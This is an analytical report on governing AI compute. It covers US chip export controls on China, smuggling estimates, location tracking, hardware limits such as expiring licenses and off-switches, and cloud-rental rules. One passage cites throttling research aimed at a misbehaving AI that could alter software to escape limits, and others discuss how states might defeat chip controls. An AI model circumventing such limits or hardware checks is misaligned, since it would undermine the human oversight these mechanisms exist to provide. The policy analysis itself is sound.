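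As of December 5, 2026, the act was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, approved the plan on December 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects were good, but the final text was not yet public. Faisal says the measure requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final rules let companies choose inventory software, they could comply by using a method that failed CSET's security test.

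In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could meet them. Foster conceded that Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine.

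Nvidia has since provided stronger evidence than Foster's recollection. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for new chips. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed self-reports the software relies on work only on its two newest chip families. The company has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse.

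Industry groups also complained in 2025 that tracking would be burdensome. The IAPS cost estimates are a fair answer to that, although they leave out the staff needed to investigate every alarm. Another worry was that tracking would take too long to introduce, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS thought that a rollout could take as little as six months.

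The objection about trust is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American regulator, and some might turn to Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contain no kill switch or back door. Supporters of the act correctly point out that pings require neither and don't reveal a chip's exact position or the data on it. But this may not reassure a customer who cannot check what else the software does, or who expects Washington to ask for more later. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three bills in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

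Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China may control it. This is a good reason not to assume that location checks show how a rival is using its compute. It is a weaker argument against the act, which aims to catch chips that have left the country of sale. Smugglers do move chips this way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

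### Can rivals see well enough to act?

Tracking some of a rival's chips falls far short of knowing how close the rival is to superintelligence. MAIM requires knowing nearly that much, because each side has to recognize a dangerous project in time to sabotage it, while leaving harmless ones alone. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that the United States and China can do this.

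Arnold's first objection concerns the evidence that states would collect. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize compute, chips and data centers, but he argues that better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter just as much and are far less visible. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The case only partly supports him, because R1 brought DeepSeek close to the leading American models but not past them, and a project short of chips would have more difficulty taking a decisive lead. But it does show that a government can count a rival's chips fairly well and still misjudge its models.

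Arnold also worries about speed. Collecting intelligence, interpreting it and deciding how to respond all take time, so a laboratory that made a sudden breakthrough might finish before its rival had understood the first reports. Both governments would know this, so each would be tempted to attack early and would fear that the other was about to.

He also expects development to be spread across too many places to watch. In 2025 he counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each decentralized to some degree, plus several in Europe. He thought China could watch its rival more easily, because American laboratories had poor security and Chinese ones worked closely with a state that can watch its own citizens. There now seem to be fewer serious candidates than he suggested, since three companies hold nearly all the top places in the public rankings, but a secret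 government project would not appear in those rankings.

Finally, spying could make matters worse. An agent who copies a laboratory's plans to find out how advanced it is can also use them to speed up his own country's project, and the victim cannot know which he intended. Both sides would tighten their security in response. They might also spread false information that understates their progress, a rational way to avoid sabotage.

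Arnold fears two kinds of mistake. The United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, and attack what turns out to be a national cloud computing program. Or American agencies could miss a new model design, and China could reach superintelligence unopposed. A government that acts on weaker evidence will tend to miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones.

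Poor visibility is a danger in any AI race, though, with or without MAIM. Two governments that each believed superintelligence would decide their future would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider striking first. Arnold treats the problem as fixable, and wants states to track more indicators, including talent, energy and algorithms, and to set clear thresholds for action.

That reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it does not show that MAIM is safe despite it. In an ordinary race, a government that misreads a stockpile of chips will probably spend more on its own laboratories, but one with sabotage plans ready and a policy of using them might attack. Limiting the policy to things outsiders can see, such as a new gigawatt data center, would prevent some of those mistakes, but it would also leave a rival free to make a breakthrough with better algorithms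 on chips it already had.

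## Cutting off chips and chipmaking machines

A government that can't tell what a rival's chips are doing can still try to reduce the rival's supply of them. The United States has tried this against China since October 2022, using export controls. These are the only strong measure that any government has used against a major rival for several years, so their results are the best evidence of what pressure short of sabotage can achieve.

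### Where a ban can act

Making an AI chip takes several industries, and a government can block a rival's access to what any of them supplies. Nvidia and a few other companies, most of them American, design the chips. TSMC in Taiwan prints the designs onto silicon, and CSIS says it made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of the best HBM. The factories depend on specialized machines, above all ASML's lithography machines, which need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers for as long as they run.

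A ban is strongest at a stage of the supply chain with few suppliers. If ten countries sell a product and nine refuse, the tenth gains customers and the target pays somewhat more. If only one company sells it, a single government can cut the target off.

The stages also differ in how quickly a ban works and how easily it can be evaded. A ban on finished chips hurts AI developers within months because they constantly need more, but chips are small and valuable, and smugglers can hide them among ordinary servers. An advanced lithography machine is harder to smuggle because it is about the size of a bus, and its maker installs it and knows where it is. But a ban on new machines takes years to have much effect, since a factory can keep using the ones it has. A ban on servicing would work faster because it affects machines already sold.

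### From October 2022 to the 2026 defense bill

The earliest American controls covered chipmaking machines and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips with certain advanced characteristics, and it tightened the rules a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. The government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 and required licenses for the H20 in April 2025.

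Washington then changed direction, lifting the H20 restrictions in July 2025. On December 8 it announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best and, according to Tang and Tran (2026), about six times as powerful as the H20. Their paper, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describes the rule that followed on January 13. The Commerce Department would judge each license application individually instead of presuming it should be denied. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent American shipments, buyers had to disclose remote users, and the chips had to pass through a laboratory in the United States so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

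The sales stalled, largely because Beijing imposed its own restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Nvidia had licenses and orders but had not shipped any H200s. American regulators required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports on condition that the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026, although it still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from selling less advanced chips in China.

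Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, two of which would tighten the rules on supply again. Neither was law as of December 5. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. An earlier version set the ban at two years, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

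The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described a bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened the part on servicing, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines. Washington would still gain leverage over factories that China has already equipped, but the effect would depend on how many permits it granted.

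Chinese chipmakers have made good use of advance warning in the past. Before the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. As a result, the controls did not fully constrain them until 2026. A long public debate followed by a 150-day grace period gives Chinese factories a similar chance to stockpile machines and spare parts.

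### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Smugglers have partly undermined the ban on finished chips. The most careful public estimates of smuggling come from Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both use known cases to estimate how many others there were.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modeled smuggling through shell companies, which buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and through cloud companies set up abroad, which buy large numbers and send some on to China. CNAS also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. Its median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

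Every smuggled chip must leave the legal market and find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the likely volume each one sold. The results are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 by the end of 2025 and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

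| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The figure of more than 450,000 chips that Tavenner attributes to CSET probably comes from the last row. It is the middle of a range whose high end is about five times its low end.

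These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second method is partly based on the CNAS model. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

In the larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent them on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth arrived, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges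 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, but Nvidia says it has found no proof that the company smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is also investigating.

The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that investigators detect a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%.

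Customs data provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, and would mean that large volumes moved through a single country.

CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than twice the Commerce Department's annual export enforcement budget of $55 million at the time.

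### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and they are much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity.

Even that overstates what China can make alone. A teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found foreign processors from TSMC and foreign memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory that suits one stage of running a model but performs poorly on much other work. The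 rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. SemiAnalysis is counting processors here, whereas Epoch AI is counting finished chips, which helps explain the gap between their estimates. Without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), many of those processors would be of little use for AI, so controls on HBM may currently be limiting Huawei more than controls on processors.

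Memory should become less of a constraint as Chinese factories expand, but China will still lack advanced lithography machines. SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030 and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

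Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is roughly 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2. China can make up some of the difference by building more power plants, which chip bans don't prevent.

### Held back or spurred on?

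Any judgment of the controls' effect since 2022 depends on a guess about what China would have done without them.

The main evidence that the controls have held China back is how little computing capacity it has. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If smuggled chips were about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, China had around two million H100-equivalents. The American data center Colossus 2 alone now has more than half that amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the gap between the two countries in the millions of chips. Smuggling on the scale seen so far would not close it. IFP, an American think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking machines prevent Huawei from producing AI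 chips at scale. Chinese developers' choices also suggest that domestic chips fall short. CNAS found that by 2025 only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

Those who think the controls have strengthened China's chip industry point to DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026. It was optimized for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it was partly trained on them. Cunningham cautions in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei did not say whether its chips had handled the most expensive one, the initial training on text. The food-delivery company Meituan goes further, saying it no longer needs imported chips for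 that stage, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. If so, the controls no longer prevent large-scale training in China, though they may still make it slower and more expensive.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says American export policy has "largely backfired" by giving up the Chinese market. He has an obvious interest in selling there, but developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips do have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way.

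Selling China more American chips would not necessarily reverse its shift toward domestic ones. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted purchases and kept pushing companies toward domestic suppliers. IFP argues that China will create demand for its own chips whatever the United States sells. Similarly, Tang and Tran think the H200 could relieve China's shortage for a while without making the country dependent on American technology.

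The two readings partly concern different controls. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while bans on memory and chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply them. A government that banned chips but kept selling the machines would give its rival's industry a protected market and the means to supply it. The MATCH Act is therefore at least as important in the long term as the ban on Blackwell sales, although the chip ban would have an effect sooner.

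The large gap in compute has so far produced a much smaller gap in models. The best released Chinese models trail American ones by an estimated three to eight months or so. More efficient training explains part of this, and Chinese developers have also rented computing abroad and trained on American models' outputs. Chinese models would probably be better without the controls, but nobody has measured how much better.

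A government that fears domination cares mostly about the ratio of compute between the two sides, which the controls have kept heavily in America's favor. One that fears losing control of AI has to worry about the absolute amount, which is still growing. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, in an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but at least ten times the present capacity of Colossus 2.

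## Limits built into the chips

An export ban takes effect at the border, and the seller has little control over a chip once it has crossed. A hardware-enabled limit is a feature of the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that restricts who can use the chip, where, or how, even after the sale. If such limits were reliable, a government could allow sales that it would otherwise ban.

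A chip with built-in limits slows down or stops if it turns up in the wrong country, while a chip that is only tracked reports its location and keeps running. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS report, that verification methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. A smuggler can hide a tracked chip by disconnecting it from the internet, but a chip that needs regular permission to run will stop if it is cut off for long enough.

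### Licenses that expire

The best-developed proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date license from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which each license is a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it has not used this license before, and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies a new license. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

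The owner can request licenses by email, so the scheme also works in data centers with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building. Because licenses expire, the regulator can stop a chip without finding it by refusing to issue new licenses, whether to one smuggler or to a whole country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a pause button for chips already in use.

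Petrie's 2024 version needs only a firmware update. He estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop, and judged from public documents that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. But someone with physical possession of the chip might tamper with it. His 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential function and needing its own authorization. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the security circuits without damaging the circuits beside them.

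Nobody has built such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by maturity and puts off-switches and hardware-enforced licenses under "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the tamper protections that smart cards and payment terminals need.

Intel and Nvidia have already sold chips with simpler limits, though neither company was trying to stop a government from bypassing them. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips, then accidentally removed the restriction from one model a few weeks later with its own software update.

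### Location locks

A location lock stops a chip from running unless it is close enough to an approved server. The lock determines this by timing signals, as in the location checks described earlier. Chips smuggled into a country outside that range would be useless. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a location lock less open to abuse than licensing, because whoever runs the servers can choose where chips work but cannot single out one customer's chips.

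Neither a location check nor a lock would affect chips that a Chinese laboratory rented abroad or that the seller had approved for use in China. The timing is hard to fake, so a state that held smuggled chips would have to attack the chip's own check or the keys behind it. Ansari says that disabling chips remotely needs more research and may be politically impossible.

### Limits on linking chips together

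*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to prevent anyone from linking enough chips for a frontier training run without permission. One is to approve a fixed group of chips that can communicate at full speed with each other but only very slowly with any others. The other is an adjustable cap, where each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and a regulator sets the maximum number. A university with 64 chips could work normally under either system.

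These limits are easier to get around than licenses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could link supposedly separate groups of chips by compromising only a few of them. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the trend weakens the limit. A cap on linking would also do little against an intelligence recursion that ran thousands of separate AI researchers, since each copy needs far fewer chips than a training run. Ansari rates on-chip versions "speculative", the lowest level of maturity.

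### What a state could do to chips it holds

Many limits work only if nobody can alter the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, explicitly assume this. They used a simulated Nvidia A100 to test ways of slowing a chip without switching it off. Cutting one type of on-chip memory to an eighth slowed the stage in which a model reads its input by 80%, but hardly affected the stage in which it writes its answer. They were mainly concerned with a misbehaving AI, which could change the software but not the circuits. A rival state with its own chip laboratories might be able to change the circuits too.

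Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. A company trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for software flaws, while a state could open up individual chips and alter them, though slowly. A laboratory that unlocked one chip a day would need 27 years to unlock 10,000, which would still be too few for a frontier training run.

The greater danger is a flaw that unlocks every chip at once, such as a stolen signing key, a firmware bug or a backdoor (a hidden way in) planted during manufacturing. Signed firmware with a bug is hard to withdraw, because owners who want to exploit the bug can refuse later updates.

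*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. It acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari thinks governments should settle for chips that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with seals on equipment. Such chips suit a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but they would be little use against a determined project that refuses inspection and is willing to be caught.

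### How quickly a mandate would spread

A limit works only in chips that have it, so a mandate's reach depends on how fast new chips outnumber old ones. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales had always grown at this rate, the total ever sold would also double every nine months, and half of it would be in chips from the latest nine months. In general,

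share of all compute ever sold that was sold in the latest t months = 1 − 2^(−t/9).

Chips sold in the latest year would account for about 60% of all compute ever sold, and chips sold in the latest two years for about 84%. The real shares are probably a little higher, because sales grew even faster before 2024.

If every advanced AI chip sold from January 2029 had to have a licensing circuit, and growth continued at the same rate, chips with the circuit would hold about 84% of the world's compute by the end of 2030. Getting the circuit into production would take longer. In 2024, Petrie expected that to take two to four years. Firmware could reach older chips sooner, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of future purchases.

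The 84% is a share of the world's compute, and the share of a rival's compute could be much lower. An American mandate would not affect chips the rival already owned, including smuggled ones, or chips it made itself. At the end of 2025, China had around two million H100-equivalents without the circuit, enough for many frontier training runs. After two years of growth at this rate, those chips would fall to about a sixth of their former share of world compute, but they could still train a dangerous model.

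Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips, some of which their makers could recall and refit. They accept that nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centers.

### The dispute over backdoors

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, Fortune (2025) reported. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had a backdoor, but American proposals for controlling chips were enough to cast suspicion on it.

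Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News. The following week, Nvidia wrote in a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems and should never have kill switches. The company called such features permanent flaws and a "gift to hackers", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

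The hospital example is weak, because most proposals concern chips for AI data centers. The worry about hackers is more serious. Anyone who stole a licensing key could authorize any chip that relied on it, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips. He proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

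The Chip Security Act includes a clause against reading it as requiring features that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes the clause in its defense of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, and says the act forbids these features. But the clause only rules out a requirement, which leaves Nvidia free to add a kill switch and Congress free to demand one later. According to CSIS, the 2025 version also ordered a study of further features, including throttling, that the government could have made mandatory within two years.

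CSIS compares the act to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s for which the government would have held keys. Foreign companies responded by selling alternatives that promised privacy. CAIS Action Fund defends location checks on the grounds that they read no data and need no new hardware. That defense would not work for a licensing circuit, which is new hardware and exists to give someone else control over the chip.

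### Would a rival accept an off-switch?

The stronger a limit is, the less reason a rival has to buy the chip. Even allies dislike depending on a supplier that keeps control over what it sells. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the United States could control it through its software. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that have no known off-switch, so it is unlikely to welcome chips that have one.

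A rival short of compute might still prefer limited chips to none, and Petrie argues that licensing could let companies sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse. But the rival could use the limited chips for chatbots and factories, and move its own unrestricted chips to its frontier project. Switching off the limited chips would then harm the rival's economy without stopping the project.

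Supporters of joint control reply that both sides might accept a limit if neither controlled it alone. Suppose every advanced chip in the United States and China needed a license from at least one of the two governments to run. A chip would then stop only if both refused to license it. Neither government could cut the other off, but together they could disable smuggled chips or enforce an agreed pause. If every chip instead needed licenses from both governments, either one could stop all the chips, including its own.

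Aarne and Petrie also describe a system in which each bloc can disable much of the other's AI compute. They compare it to a less explosive form of MAIM, because the trailing side could use its veto to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. This could halt a rival's project, but the leading country would have to give its rival the power to shut down much of its economy. The version in which either government's license is enough would be easier to accept, but neither government could use it to stop the other.

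Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand chips, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 10,000 tampered chips, it is over 99.99%, though the inspectors would still have to recognize the tampering.

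Aarne and Petrie calculate that such agreements could hold if each side valued winning the AI race only moderately more than keeping the present balance of power (about 1.5 times as much in their example) and saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an unrestrained race. The backers of a determined project probably value winning far more than that. Aarne and Petrie also worry that one state might secretly unlock its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. They think this possibility alone could make major states refuse an agreement with rules built into the chips.

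Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a keyholder does not respond. A state that could make its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for the other states to notice and react, but those states would then need another way to stop it.

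## Denying cloud computing and access to models

A company that can't buy AI chips can often rent them. Engineers in Beijing, for example, can send code and data over the internet to chips in a Malaysian data center and download the trained model, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

American export controls for years did not cover cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. Sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered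 Entities* (2026) explains. But the same company could rent thousands of those chips without a license. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over smuggling, also rents out computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

### What a cloud provider can see

A provider can check its customers' identities, much as a bank does, but it also has to trace each customer's ownership to the top. A customer in Singapore might belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands that is owned by a firm in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200 sales already required buyers to run such checks on their remote users.

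The provider also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, even if it never looks at the customer's data. Few customers other than AI developers need 20,000 chips for three months. A government could require providers to report any job of that size, but the Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, is much weaker. It would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would therefore rely on companies to inform on some of their largest customers. Even mandatory reporting could miss a customer who split the work among several providers.

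### The rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has also restricted renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" compute to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a license. Operators already serving them have until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or risk losing access to future chips.

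The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs.

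The rule adds together data centers that are linked to share work, which makes it harder to split a training run among them. It might not cover a developer who rents 700 H100s from each of 30 unrelated operators. Those 21,000 scattered chips would be awkward to use for the initial training of a large model, but they could run thousands of AI systems working separately as researchers.

An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, also makes restrictions harder to enforce, because recommenders can run on the same chips as other AI models. An operator that rents chips to a social media company for its recommender would have to find out whether the company was also using them to train a chatbot.

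Washington has power over a Malaysian operator because the operator needs more American chips. BIS also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten chip licensing for them. These threats matter little to an operator that uses Huawei's chips and has no plans to buy Nvidia's.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use itself, including by requiring licenses and imposing penalties. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it, and it is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but calls the Senate version's definition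 of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

The act would still matter now that the rule exists. The rule applies to chips exported to overseas data centers, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A later administration could also withdraw the rule. The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced.

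### Faster than a chip ban, but narrower

A cloud provider can close a rival's account in an afternoon and immediately stop its training run, whereas a chip ban leaves the rival with every chip it already has. The provider can reopen the account the next week if the two governments settle their dispute. Closing an account doesn't require breaking into a building or a computer system. The 90-day grace period in the November rule is a political choice, since the technology would allow a cutoff the same day.

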